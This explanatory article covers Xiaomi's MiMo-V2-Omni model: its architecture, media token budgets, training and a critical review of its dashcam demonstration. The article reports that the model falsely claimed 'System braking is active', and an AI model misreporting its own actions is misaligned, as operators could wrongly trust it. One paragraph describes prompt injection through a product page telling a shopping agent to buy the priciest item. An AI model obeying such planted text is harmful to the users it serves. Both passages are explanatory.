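# Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Omni: a model that sees, hears and acts

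## What is MiMo-V2-Omni, and where did it come from?

MiMo-V2-Omni was an AI model from Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of smartphones, electric cars and home appliances. It took in text, images, video and audio, answered in text, and could operate software such as a web browser. Xiaomi released it on 19 March 2026, Beijing time, together with MiMo-V2-Pro, a larger model for directing long tasks, and MiMo-V2-TTS, which turns text into speech. Customers paid by use until the model went out of service in the summer of 2026.

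In its launch announcement, Xiaomi called the model "omni-modal" and "agentic". An omni-modal model handles text, images, video and audio in one system, so developers don't have to connect a speech recogniser and an image describer to a language model. "Agentic" means that the model could choose steps in a task and have software carry them out. Developers could reach it through Xiaomi's own platform or through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. According to OpenRouter's listing, *MiMo-V2-Omni* (2026), no provider has served the model since 6 July 2026. According to a copy of that listing, also titled *MiMo-V2-Omni*, the model accepts four kinds of input, produces text and can take up to 262,144 tokens per request.

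MiMo-V2-Omni was proprietary. Customers could only send it requests and receive answers. Xiaomi did not release the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it behaves, or disclose how many there were. The earlier MiMo models had open weights, which anyone could download and run, and came with long technical reports. For MiMo-V2-Omni, Xiaomi published scores, demonstrations and a short description of the design.

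### How an agent gets through a task

A language model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. The context window is the most tokens a model can handle in one request, including the user's instructions, any attached material and the record of earlier steps. MiMo-V2-Omni has a context window of 262,144 tokens, which OpenRouter's listing gives as both 256K (256 times 1,024) and 262K.

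Xiaomi described MiMo-V2-Omni on its product page as image, video and audio encoders feeding one shared backbone. An encoder is a network that turns an image, a video or a sound into vectors, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process. The backbone is the central language model, which receives the encoders' output and does the reasoning.

An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a kettle for under 200 yuan. The model has no mouse or keyboard, so it works through an agent framework, a separate program that carries out the chosen actions and reports the results. (Xiaomi's demonstrations used OpenClaw, an open-source framework popular in China that spring.) The framework opens a shop's website and sends the model a screenshot, in which the model has to find the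 search box. Locating the place on a screen that matches a described button or field is called graphical user interface (GUI) grounding. The model then writes a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and its arguments, such as "click" and a pair of coordinates. The framework clicks and sends a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the kettle is in the basket or something goes wrong.

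Prompt injection is one risk. A dishonest seller could put a line on the product page telling shopping assistants to order the most expensive kettle. The model receives that line through the same channel as the price and the reviews, and may follow it even though the user never asked for that. Instructions hidden in an image or a recording can work the same way, so a model that accepts more kinds of input offers more places to hide them.

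### The models before it

The family began on 30 April 2025 with MiMo-7B, a text model with seven billion parameters (weights). In a post that The Edge Singapore quoted, Xiaomi called the model "the first taste of our newly established core AI model team" and conceded that 2025 might seem late to start.

MiMo-7B contributed strong reasoning in a small model. Most successful reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, had started from much larger models, often with around 32 billion parameters. Xiaomi's LLM-Core team argued in *MiMo* (2025) that a small model could compete if its initial training contained enough worked reasoning. The team trained MiMo-7B on about 25 trillion tokens, raising mathematics and code to roughly 70 per cent of the mixture in the second stage. It then rewarded the model for correct solutions to 130,000 mathematics and programming problems whose answers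 a program could check. The finished version scored 55.4 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, 4.7 points above OpenAI's o1-mini.

MiMo-VL, which followed in June 2025, added vision and training in operating screens. The team connected an image encoder to MiMo-7B through a small network and trained the combination on 2.4 trillion tokens. The screen data described in *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) is the part most relevant to the later agents. The team trained the model to locate interface elements from descriptions and to infer what action had been taken between two screenshots. It also converted taps, clicks and keystrokes from phones, websites and desktop programs into one common set of actions, and generated many Chinese-language screens because the public data had too few. On OSWorld-G, a test of GUI grounding, the model scored 56.1 according to the report's abstract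 and 54.7 according to its introduction. Both figures are higher than the score of UI-TARS, a model built specifically for operating interfaces.

According to the same report, when the team applied reinforcement learning to reasoning, perception, grounding and human preferences at once, the tasks interfered with one another, and steady improvement on all of them was hard to achieve. Xiaomi later wrote that in MiMo-V2-Omni the different kinds of input strengthened each other instead of competing. That may be true, but its own researchers had found the opposite problem less than a year earlier, and the launch announcement includes no experiment that isolates the effect.

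The team added hearing with MiMo-Audio, described in *MiMo-Audio* (2025), a report posted that December. The team's method of splitting up sound produced 200 audio tokens a second, far more than the words spoken in that second would need. An additional encoder therefore grouped the tokens so that the language model, which again started out as MiMo-7B, received only 6.25 units a second. The team trained the system on more than 100 million hours of audio, by its own account ten times as much as any open speech model had used. Given a few examples in the request, the model could perform tasks absent from its training data, such as converting one voice into another. MiMo-Audio could also speak, but Xiaomi put listening and speaking in separate models in its March 2026 releases, so MiMo-V2-Omni could listen but not speak.

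MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, brought scale, long context and training for agent work. It had 309 billion parameters but used only 15 billion for each token. In this mixture-of-experts design, most layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through eight of them. The team also made attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, more efficient. According to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), 39 of the 48 layers used only the last 128 tokens, while the other nine could use the whole text. For long inputs, this cut the memory and computation needed for attention nearly sixfold, which made a 256K-token window practical.

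In trials on a smaller 32-billion-parameter model, the version with a 128-token window matched or beat a version with full attention on most tests, provided that each attention unit had a learned way to attend to nothing. A wider window of 512 tokens did worse on long texts. The team guessed that a narrow window forces layers to specialise clearly, with some handling nearby words and others handling distant ones. It presented this only as an observation from its own settings.

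Flash also introduced a new way of combining skills. The team first trained separate specialist models, then trained a single student model to learn from all of them, with the relevant specialist scoring every token the student wrote. One stated purpose was to correct imbalance between capabilities, which looks like a response to the trouble with MiMo-VL. Flash solved 73.4 per cent of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs.

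Xiaomi did not name MiMo-V2-Omni's backbone on the product page or in the launch announcement. The model may combine the vision capabilities of MiMo-VL and the audio capabilities of MiMo-Audio with a backbone like Flash. The 256K context window it shares with Flash is consistent with this, but the lineage remains an inference from Xiaomi's earlier models.

### Luo Fuli and Xiaomi's reasons

The MiMo team's leader, Luo Fuli, was born in 1995, studied at Peking University and worked at DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose low-cost models set off a worldwide fall in technology shares in early 2025. She joined Xiaomi late in 2025, after MiMo-7B and MiMo-VL had come out. Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, said the average age of the team behind MiMo-V2-Pro was 25.

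Luo's views help explain why the team wanted a model that did more than read. In Peking University's January 2026 profile, *How Luo Fuli Keeps an Earthy Touch*, she pointed out that a one-year-old who cannot yet talk can understand its parents' emotions from eye contact, which the most advanced AI systems could not do. She believes intelligence develops through observation, feedback and direct contact with the physical world, and that text alone is not enough. Xiaomi makes the same argument on its product page for MiMo-V2-Omni, using robot arms and self-driving cars as examples.

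The company also had commercial reasons. It sells phones, cars and appliances, and wants them to work as one system. Zhang (2026), in *Xiaomi to Invest Over USD8.7 Billion in AI During Next Three Years*, reported that MiClaw, Xiaomi's first AI agent for smartphones, had entered closed testing that March. MiClaw ran on MiMo models and connected to the phone's operating system and what Xiaomi calls its people-car-home system. Such an agent handles a customer's messages, purchases and perhaps car, and a company that rents the underlying model from a competitor depends on that competitor's prices and decisions. A second motive was income. Park and Baptista explained for Reuters that price wars had squeezed earnings from Chinese chatbots, and that technology firms hoped to earn more from agents because agents use far more tokens.

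On 19 March, at the launch of a new version of its SU7 car, Lei pledged at least 60 billion yuan ($8.7 billion) for AI over three years. He did not specify what the money would go to, according to The Standard's *China's Xiaomi to invest $8.7 bn in AI over three years*. Reports of the 2026 figure differ slightly. Park and Baptista reported Lei as saying that the year's AI research budget had already risen above an earlier figure of 16 billion yuan. Less than two weeks later, TechNode's *Xiaomi CEO Lei Jun announces launch of AI talent recruitment programme* (2026) again gave 16 billion, but for research and capital spending together. The hiring drive Lei announced at the same time covered model training, AI that runs on devices, and AI for cars.

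### Healer Alpha and Hunter Alpha

On 11 March 2026, two models without a named maker, Healer Alpha and Hunter Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *Healer Alpha* (2026) advertised a model with "vision, hearing, reasoning, and action capabilities" and now identifies it as an early test version of MiMo-V2-Omni. Hunter Alpha was an early build of MiMo-V2-Pro. Developers used Healer Alpha for a week before they knew who had made it. It was free and already had the final product's 262,144-token context window, but the provider logged every request and answer and reserved the right to train on them.

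Anonymous tests of this kind were common by then. In February a model called Pony Alpha had appeared on OpenRouter, and five days later the Chinese company Zhipu AI confirmed that the model was part of its GLM-5 system. Testing anonymously gives a developer real tasks from users and feedback that isn't influenced by its reputation.

Hunter Alpha drew almost all the public curiosity. Many users took it for DeepSeek's next model, V4, which Chinese media expected as early as April. *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reported that Hunter Alpha's profile listed one trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens, close to what local media had predicted for V4. When Reuters questioned the chatbot, it described itself as a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025, the same cutoff that DeepSeek's chatbot gave, and declined to name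 its developer. None of this singled out DeepSeek, since another Chinese laboratory could have trained on data of the same age. The head of the team had, however, worked on DeepSeek's R1.

On 18 March Xiaomi acknowledged that Hunter Alpha was its model. Luo called the release "a quiet ambush" and said the shift from chatbots to agents had happened so fast that her team could hardly believe it. By Xiaomi's count, Hunter Alpha had processed more than a trillion tokens and led OpenRouter's daily chart on several days. Those numbers show real demand, although for a free model. They describe the use of MiMo-V2-Pro's predecessor and don't measure how many people tried Healer Alpha.

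Sources date the release to either 18 or 19 March, probably because of the time difference. Beijing was eight hours ahead of Greenwich and twelve ahead of New York that month, so a launch in the first hours of 19 March in Beijing fell on the 18th in Europe and America. OpenRouter gives 18 March. Baptista (2026) gives the same date in a Reuters story on the reveal datelined Beijing, which suggests that the news broke close to midnight there. Luo's post about the "ambush" and Lei's investment pledge came on Thursday the 19th, and much of the press coverage uses that date.

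## How does the model take in images, video and sound?

Xiaomi disclosed little about how it built MiMo-V2-Omni beyond the basic layout of encoders and a shared backbone. The model accepted a video's pictures and soundtrack together, so it could relate a noise to what was on screen at that moment. It could also produce tool calls and screen positions directly, so developers did not need a separate program to turn descriptions into actions.

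Xiaomi says it trained the model "to anticipate the future, not just describe the present", so that the model would learn what is in a scene, what will happen next and what to do about it. A team could do this in several ways, such as cutting clips short and training the model to write what comes next, or training it to predict the encoder's vectors for later frames. A text exercise seems likelier because the finished model produced only text. Xiaomi had already trained MiMo-VL on a similar task, in which it inferred the action that took place between two screenshots.

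Xiaomi did not describe MiMo-V2-Omni's training data or recipe, and it doesn't seem to have published a technical report since. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Series* page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, listed papers on MiMo-V2-Flash and on an attention method called HySparse, but none on MiMo-V2-Omni. The detailed accounts cover its successors: MiMo-V2.5, released about five weeks later, and MiMo-V2.6, which Xiaomi's LLM-Core team described that October in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Developer documentation that names MiMo-V2-Omni gives a few facts about its internals, but the rest has to be inferred from these related models.

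### The closest published designs

MiMo-V2.5 is probably the best guide to how MiMo-V2-Omni takes in media. It took the same four kinds of input, and the developer documentation put both models in the same category, with the same media settings. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.5 on 48 trillion tokens, which is hard to do in the five weeks between the two launches, so much of the work probably took place before MiMo-V2-Omni's launch or alongside it. The two models may have differed in size, and Xiaomi has not said whether they shared any weights.

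MiMo-V2.5 had 310 billion parameters and used 15 billion of them for each token. Its backbone followed the mixture-of-experts design of MiMo-V2-Flash. Using only a few experts for each token matters more for video than for chat, because the model must process every token and a few minutes of video can produce a hundred thousand.

The backbone also kept Flash's mix of five sliding-window attention layers, limited to the last 128 tokens, for every global attention layer, which can use the whole input. The first layer was an exception and used global attention.

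Multi-token prediction made the output faster. A language model normally runs through all its layers once for each token it writes. Flash had three small extra layers that predicted the next few tokens, and the backbone checked those predictions in a single pass, keeping them up to the first wrong one. In its release note for Flash, Xiaomi reported that this made generation 2.5 to 3.7 times faster. MiMo-V2.5 also had three such layers.

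The encoders were small by comparison. A user's copy of Xiaomi's model card on Hugging Face lists 729 million parameters for the vision encoder and 261 million for the audio encoder, or about one billion together. vLLM's *MiMo-V2.5*, a guide from an open-source project for running models, repeats both figures. The copy's backbone figures also match those on Xiaomi's own card for the larger sister model, Hugging Face's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*. The LLM-Core team later reported 681 million parameters for a vision encoder with the same layer arrangement. The difference may arise because that count excludes the projectors, the small networks that fit an encoder's output to the backbone.

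MiMo-V2.5 used a single vision encoder for both images and video, so the "image, video and audio encoders" of MiMo-V2-Omni may have been two networks rather than three.

### From a video file to a written answer

One of Xiaomi's demonstrations used a dashcam film lasting 6 minutes 37 seconds. Suppose it was in 1080p (1,920 by 1,080 pixels). The service first sampled still frames from the film, by default two a second, though developers could set any rate from 0.1 to 10. At the default rate, the film yields 794 frames.

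If those frames had filled the 262,144-token window, each could have used at most 330 tokens. The real figure was probably less than half. Xiaomi's *Video Understanding*, a guide to MiMo-V2.6, includes a program that estimates how many tokens a video will use. For this film, the program shrinks each frame to 736 by 384 pixels and handles the frames in pairs, each covering one second. The encoder divides each pair into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and later merges every four neighbouring patches into one vector. Each pair becomes 276 tokens, or 138 per frame.

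One token therefore represents a patch of the original picture about 83 pixels wide and 90 high, over a full second. The vector can hold a lot of information about that patch, but detail lost when the frame was shrunk can't be recovered. A number plate or a distant cyclist might be lost this way.

In the vision encoder, 24 of the 28 layers are local: they treat the grid of patches as one long line and relate each patch to the 64 before it and the 64 after it. Some of them order the line row by row and others column by column, so information spreads both horizontally and vertically. The other four layers are global and relate all the patches to one another. The older MiMo-VL divided the picture into fixed windows, which could split an object lying across a boundary. The local layers here use sliding windows, which overlap, so information can spread across the picture from layer to layer.

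Sound is processed separately. In MiMo-V2.6, the software first turns the soundtrack into a spectrogram, a record of the sound's energy at each pitch, divided into 100 slices a second. The audio encoder reduces these to 25 slices a second and describes each slice with 20 codes. The first code gives a rough match from a learned list, and each later code corrects part of the remaining error. A second network combines the codes for each slice, groups the slices in fours and passes one vector per group to the backbone. The backbone therefore receives 6.25 vectors a second, the same rate as in MiMo-Audio.

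MiMo-Audio reached that rate from 200 codes a second, while MiMo-V2.6 starts from 500, so the later encoder can represent sound in more detail without lengthening the backbone's input. The number of codes MiMo-V2-Omni used is unknown, but Xiaomi's *音频理解* ("audio understanding"), an April 2026 guide that names the model, gives its final rate as about 6.25 tokens per second of audio.

The pictures, the sound and the user's question then form one sequence. In the MiMo-V2.6 program, each pair of frames also comes with a timestamp of three text tokens and two marker tokens. Such timestamps would explain how a model can report the second at which a car pulled out. The whole film comes to about 114,000 tokens, or 44 per cent of MiMo-V2-Omni's context window, and only about 2,500 of those tokens are for the soundtrack.

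One second of video takes 276 tokens, more than twice the backbone's 128-token window. If MiMo-V2-Omni had Flash's backbone, a sliding-window layer could not relate the top of a picture to the bottom, or one second to the next. Five consecutive sliding-window layers can pass information back across about 640 tokens, a little over two seconds of video. Linking a pedestrian to the same pedestrian ten seconds later would depend on the nine global layers. The 128-token window covers much more sound, about 20 seconds of speech.

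The backbone then writes its reasoning and answer with the whole film in its context, including everything that happens after the moment it is describing. The program also needs the film's length before it can set the frame size. Both facts are consistent with Xiaomi's admission that the model "processes clips" and did not yet work on live streams.

Only one example allows a direct check of how well the MiMo-V2.6 figures apply to MiMo-V2-Omni, a short clip of a kitten that Xiaomi used in its guides. *视频理解* ("video understanding"), a reseller's copy of the guide from the week of the launch, records that MiMo-V2-Omni used 1,170 tokens for the pictures and 20 for the sound. At the same settings, MiMo-V2.6-Pro used 1,144 and 19. The totals differ by about two per cent, which suggests that the two models prepared video in nearly the same way.

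Their answers differed on one point. MiMo-V2-Omni wrote that the kitten licked its nose or lips, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro wrote that it opened its mouth as if to meow or yawn. The audio count implies that the clip lasted about three seconds, so each model received only about six frames, and a quick mouth movement might appear in one or two of them. A higher sampling rate would be the obvious remedy, but it would cost more.

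### How much fits in one request

The MiMo-V2.6 program never takes more than 2,048 frames from a video and aims to keep the pictures within 131,072 tokens. That ceiling is exactly half of MiMo-V2-Omni's context window. It is an odd limit for MiMo-V2.6, which can handle a million tokens, and Xiaomi may have carried it over from a model with a 256K window. The program gives these results for 1080p video at the default settings:

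| Length of video | Frames used | Size of each frame | Tokens per pair of frames | Total tokens, with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 120 | 736 × 384 | 276 | 17,240 |
| 6 min 37 s | 794 | 736 × 384 | 276 | 114,043 |
| 17 min 4 s | 2,048 | 480 × 256 | 120 | 134,405 |
| 1 hour | 2,048 | 480 × 256 | 120 | 150,505 |

An hour of video produces only a third more input than the dashcam film because the program discards so much of it. For videos longer than about seven minutes, the program starts to reduce the allowance for each frame. Beyond 17 minutes, it also spaces the frames further apart, to nearly two seconds in an hour-long video. If MiMo-V2-Omni worked the same way, the dashcam film was just short enough to avoid both reductions.

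Developers could also ask for the "max" resolution instead of the default. This makes a large difference for short clips, because the program then keeps 1080p frames at about their full size, at 2,040 tokens a pair, in videos of up to about a minute. For the dashcam film, it raises the number of tokens per pair only from 276 to 312, because the overall ceiling limits the increase. Anyone who needed fine detail from a long recording would have done better to cut it up and send the important parts separately.

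Screenshots raise a similar problem for agents. If a still image used the same number of tokens per pixel, a full-size 1080p screenshot would take about 2,000 tokens. An agent that kept every screenshot would fill the context window in fewer than 130 steps, even before counting its reasoning.

Audio can run much longer. Xiaomi claimed that the model could handle more than ten hours of continuous sound. At the documented rate of 6.25 tokens per second, ten hours takes 225,000 tokens, which fits in the 262,144-token window with about 37,000 to spare. The default limit on an answer was 32,768 tokens. If the answer had to share the window, as in most language models, reserving room for an answer of that length would leave space for about 10 hours and 12 minutes of audio.

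That is so close to Xiaomi's "over 10 hours" that the figure may simply be what the window could hold. The arithmetic shows that a recording of that length could fit. Xiaomi's further claim that the model worked at this scale "without degradation" needs other evidence, such as the model's answers to questions about details from the first, fifth and ninth hours.

File size was a tighter limit in practice. The audio guide allowed 100 MB for a file sent by web address. At 128 kilobits a second, a common rate for podcasts, a recording reaches that size after about an hour and three quarters. A ten-hour recording fits only at about 22 kilobits a second. The guide permitted several files in one request, so users could either split a long recording or compress it heavily.

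### How Xiaomi trained the later models

Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.5 in five stages. The first used only text, to build the language model. The second was short and adjusted the projectors so that the encoders' vectors suited the backbone. The third was large-scale training on images, video and audio. The fourth trained the model on worked examples, many of them agent tasks, and lengthened the context window from 32K to 256K and then to a million tokens. The fifth combined reinforcement learning with the method from Flash in which one student model learns from several specialists.

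The encoders were trained separately beforehand. According to the LLM-Core team, the vision encoder started from scratch, attached to a small language model, and the pair learned only by producing the right text about images. The team skipped the common first step of teaching the encoder to match images with captions. It kept the small language model trainable throughout because this gave the encoder steadier and more meaningful corrections. The encoder trained on more than four trillion image tokens. The audio encoder of MiMo-V2.5 started from MiMo-Audio's weights.

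This order of training is hard to reconcile with Xiaomi's product page, which says MiMo-V2-Omni learned to perceive, predict and act "from the very first training step". MiMo-V2.5 and MiMo-V2.6 both trained only on text in their first stage. Xiaomi may have trained MiMo-V2-Omni differently and then changed its method within weeks, but it seems more likely that the phrase referred to the first step of the multimodal stage, or that it was marketing.

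*MiMo-V2.6* also lists the kinds of data in its multimodal stage. The visual data includes captions, text in images, screens, video and code that reproduces a picture. The audio data consists of mixed speech and text, transcription, and descriptions of sounds. Predicting what happens next, which Xiaomi presented as distinctive of MiMo-V2-Omni's training, is not listed as a separate task, although it could be part of the video data. It is therefore the part of the training with the least published detail.

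### Does the model pay a "tax" for its extra senses?

Training a language model on pictures and sound can make it worse at text, because the same parameters have to handle all three. If the number of training tokens is fixed, every image token also replaces a text token. Xiaomi wrote that its benchmark results "prove" that the unified design "pays no tax" for its additional abilities.

Xiaomi compared MiMo-V2-Omni with other companies' models, which differ from it in size, data and training. A good score therefore shows that the model was strong, but not whether it would have been stronger without images and sound.

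The training order of the later models suggests a proper way to test the claim. A team could make two copies of the language model at the end of the text stage, then train one on text, images, video and audio and the other on text alone, using the same amount of computation. Both would then get the same agent training and take the same text and programming tests. If they scored alike, the claim would hold. A third copy, trained on images but not sound, would show whether training on sound interferes with understanding images. This would be very expensive at full size, but the team had already tested Flash's attention design on a smaller model and could have done the same here.

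Xiaomi's published research reports different results from training on several kinds of task at once. With MiMo-VL, the tasks interfered with one another during reinforcement learning. With MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi mixed programming, office, visual and security tasks in the same training run, and results improved in all four areas. On DeepSWE, a programming test, the larger model rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and the smaller one from 48.7 to 65.7. So mixing tasks need not stop progress, at least with a far larger model and better methods. But the reported gains compare each model with its own earlier state, and training on programming alone might have produced larger gains.

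Adding images, video and sound to a model can also require extra computation. The smaller MiMo-V2.6 model trained on 26 trillion tokens of text and then on another 22 trillion in the multimodal stage, nearly doubling the total. The larger one trained on 27 trillion tokens of text and only three trillion in the multimodal stage. If Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Omni like the smaller model, it may well have preserved the text abilities by training for much longer. The extra computation would be reasonable for a company that wants one model for phones, cars and appliances.

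## What did the dashcam, film and podcast demonstrations show?

Xiaomi used five worked examples to present MiMo-V2-Omni. In two, the model operated a browser. The other three tested how well it understood dashcam footage, a film scene and a very long podcast. According to Xiaomi, the answers about the drive and the film are unedited, and all three answers contain mistakes that a reader can find. But the company chose the examples and did not say how many others it had tried. Each answer therefore shows something the model did once, and we don't know how often it would have succeeded.

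### The drive through a coastal town

Xiaomi gave the model the dashcam film of 6 minutes 37 seconds and a single instruction: act as the visual brain of a self-driving system and identify safety risks in real time. The answer divided the drive into five stretches, from a roundabout and coast road to a bus station, and listed 19 timed hazards. Five of them show the range:

| Time | What the model reported seeing | What it thought could follow |
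|---|---|---|
| 00:22 | A silver SUV enters the road from the left | A collision, unless the car slows at once |
| 02:26 | A street-cleaning vehicle moves slowly ahead | A sudden sideways movement towards the gutter |
| 02:59 | A pedestrian in a pink shirt crosses mid-block | Nothing further |
| 04:51 | A woman with a stroller stands at a corner, partly in the road | A few more feet would put her in the car's path |
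| 05:56 | Large buses stand at the station on the right | Pedestrians step out from behind a bus |

This is an impressive description of the film. The entries follow the drive in order and focus on what a driver would care about. The buses are a good example because the danger there comes from people the camera could not see.

Some of the reasoning is poor. The model wrote that the stroller "increases the stopping distance required" if the woman slips or drops something, but a stroller has no effect on how quickly a car can stop. At 04:13, where two pedestrians cross ahead, the model added, "System braking is active." The model was describing a recording and could return only text, so it could not have been braking the car. It may have detected the car slowing down, or it may have kept up the role that the instruction gave it. The claim is harmless in a commentary on a film, but in a real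 control system, a false report of braking could persuade an operator that the car was already dealing with the danger.

Xiaomi did not report how many hazards the model missed or how many of its warnings were unnecessary. To count either, people would have to mark the hazards in the dashcam footage and compare their list with the model's. The model averaged one warning every 21 seconds on a drive in which it mentioned no collision. A driver who heard every warning read aloud might well switch the system off.

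### Why a finished film does not test anticipation

Xiaomi titled this case "Crisis Prediction" and argued that self-driving needs a model that can anticipate danger. The demonstration could not test this ability, because the model did not work on live streams and had the whole video before it started writing. Its warning about the SUV at 00:22, though written in the present tense, may have drawn on the frames from 00:23 onwards.

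Researchers in accident anticipation define the task more strictly. In *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025), the system receives only the current and earlier frames and must judge whether an accident is likely soon. The aim is to catch as many accidents as possible, as early as possible, while keeping false alarms below an acceptable limit.

Xiaomi could have run such a test by cutting the same film at 00:15, asking the model what might happen in the next ten seconds, and repeating the question with slightly later cuts. A model that anticipated the danger would have mentioned the side road, or a vehicle waiting in it, in response to a clip that ended before the SUV pulled out.

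The model would also have to make definite predictions. Its 19 entries contain no prediction that a particular road user will do a particular thing by a particular time. Each describes something already happening, a feature of the road, or something that might happen. At 06:18, for example, the model wrote that pedestrians on a traffic island "may step off the island unexpectedly". That is true whether or not they step off, so it can't count as a successful prediction.

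### How researchers measure hazard anticipation

Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Observe Before You Alert*, turned four collections of dashcam footage into a test that requires one decision per second. At each step, the system receives only eight frames, all from before that moment, and chooses to stay silent, keep observing or alert the driver. The right time to alert is normally the last five seconds before a collision. In clips where nothing goes wrong, the system should stay silent throughout.

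By that rule, all 19 of MiMo-V2-Omni's warnings would count as false alarms if the drive passed without incident. That would be a harsh standard for a model that was asked for potential risks. But a warning system, unlike a list of hazards, has to select the few worth interrupting the driver for.

The researchers combined four quantities into one score:

DAUS = (M × R × P × U)^(1/4)

M measures how well the system ranks dangerous moments above safe ones at different times before an accident. R is the share of dangerous videos in which it raises an alert, and P is the share of the time it spends alerting that is justified. U is the average warning time as a fraction of a target, capped at 1. The score multiplies these, so a system that catches every accident by sounding the alarm constantly still scores badly.

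Their own system, VLAlert, which was trained for this job, scored 0.488, against 0.475 for the best of the others they tested. It raised an alert in 88 per cent of the dangerous videos, but only 19 per cent of the seconds it spent alerting fell in the right window.

Wang and colleagues then used 221 clips in which human drivers had taken over from a driver-assistance system. VLAlert gave a warning in the five seconds before 88.7 per cent of the takeovers. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model from Google used without further training, did so before only 3.2 per cent. The same Gemini model had detected 71 per cent of the dangerous videos on the main test, where the researchers set an alarm threshold for each model's danger score. Its difficulty therefore seems to have been partly in deciding when to warn. MiMo-V2-Omni was a different and probably much stronger model, so it could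 have scored far higher. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that describes a street fluently will also give timely warnings.

A second system, BADAS-2.0, comes from the dashcam company Nexar. In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 888 short clips of less common situations, such as animals on the road, fog and overtaking. It warned before 91.3 per cent of the events, on average 1.31 seconds ahead. A car at 50 km/h covers about 18 metres in that time. The system did worst on clips with animals, where it warned before 78.9 per cent of the events.

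The average warning time can mislead on its own because it covers only the events a system detects. The smallest version of BADAS-2.0 had a longer average, 1.46 seconds, but caught only 85.5 per cent of the events. It missed more of the dangers that develop late, so its average left them out.

In a separate test with one two-second window per video, BADAS-2.0 raised a false alarm in 4.6 per cent of the safe clips. Half an hour of driving contains 900 such windows, so that rate would produce about 40 false alarms if ordinary roads were as confusing as the test clips. Real driving is probably easier, but even a low rate per clip can produce too many false alarms for a driver.

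Goldshmidt and colleagues also compared BADAS-2.0 with general models, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of dangerous clips from safe ones. On one collection of traffic incidents, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 0.639 before training on Nexar's data and 0.882 after. BADAS-2.0 scored 0.991 with only 300 million parameters. It builds on V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta that learned by predicting hidden parts of videos. It also predicts a vector representation of the scene one second ahead. The team suggests that this kind of training suits collisions better than learning to produce text. Nexar has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the difference in scores is large.

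Xiaomi also said it had trained MiMo-V2-Omni to anticipate the future. If that training worked, the model might have done better than Gemini. Running it on one of these tests would have shown whether it did.

### What Xiaomi's cars used instead

Drivers also need warnings quickly. BADAS-2.0 analyses eight frames a second, which leaves 125 milliseconds for each decision. It needed 41 milliseconds on a computer designed for vehicles and robots. Customers reached MiMo-V2-Omni over the internet, and it wrote its answer token by token, both of which add delay. Xiaomi gave no response time for the dashcam case. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres during each second of delay. At the default sampling rate, half a second could also pass before the model received the first frame showing a new danger.

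Reliability is harder still to show, and one good answer about one drive can't establish it, because a system can work on ordinary roads for months and then fail in a rare situation. Xiaomi recalled 116,887 cars in China because their highway assistance might not recognise or respond properly to extreme situations, according to *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The company planned to fix the fault with a software update.

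Xiaomi does not appear to have used MiMo-V2-Omni to drive its cars. 格子衫程序员 (2026), a user of the Chinese portal Sina, wrote in *小米SU7的自动驾驶辅助功能怎么样？* ("how good is the SU7's driver assistance?") that the 2026 SU7 introduced a separate driving model called XLA, which turns sensor data directly into control signals. The car carries a laser scanner, radar and 11 cameras, whereas MiMo-V2-Omni had one dashcam film. This is a weak source, but a later news report also points to a separate system. According to 凤凰网's *小米HAD 1.20广州车展发布* (2026), Xiaomi presented a new version of its driver assistance at the Guangzhou motor show on 27 November. The software uses a record of the past 20 seconds to interpret a neighbouring car's behaviour, and predicts that car's path for the next six seconds. The prediction runs on board. The report does not mention MiMo-V2-Omni, which Xiaomi had withdrawn by then.

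The MiMo family does include a model for driving research. *MiMo-Embodied* (Xiaomi Embodied Intelligence Team, 2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model for robots and cars, based on MiMo-VL. The team trained it first on robot tasks, then on driving, then on step-by-step reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning. The driving data covered what is on the road, what other road users intend and what the car should do.

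Unlike the dashcam demonstration, the planning tests did not show the model what happened next, and they required a definite answer. In one, the model received five frames from the front camera, half a second apart, and had to plot the car's path for the next three seconds. The team measured how far this path was from the one an expert human driver had taken. The model's errors were smaller than those of Qwen2.5-VL, a general model of the same size that the team had trained on the same data, and its advantage was greatest in turns, lane changes and manoeuvres around obstacles.

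This was an open-loop test, meaning that the planned path never affected what the camera saw next. When a model steers a car, a small steering error changes the next image, and errors can build up. Good open-loop results are therefore only an early step towards a model that can drive.

On NAVSIM, a public planning test, MiMo-Embodied received one image, the car's current state and a direction such as "turn left", and planned four seconds ahead. The score combines factors such as collisions, staying on the drivable road, comfort and progress. With an added planning network and further reinforcement learning, MiMo-Embodied scored 91.0, compared with 90.4 for ReCogDrive, a comparable system.

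In the same report, specialised training raised the average score on the driving tests from 32.7 for MiMo-VL, the general model it started from, to 63.4 for MiMo-Embodied. Some of that gain probably came from familiarity, since the team trained on several of the collections the tests come from. Training on driving alone made the model worse at robot tasks, while training on both at once gave a lower driving score than training on driving alone. Training in stages gave the best scores on both. Tasks had also interfered with one another in MiMo-VL's training, which suggests that a general model like MiMo-V2-Omni would have needed much more work before it was useful in a car.

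### The film clip

For the second case, Xiaomi used a scene from a film it called *The Good Thing*. A girl in a recording studio listens to everyday sounds through headphones and says what she imagines. The scene cuts to the housework that made the sounds.

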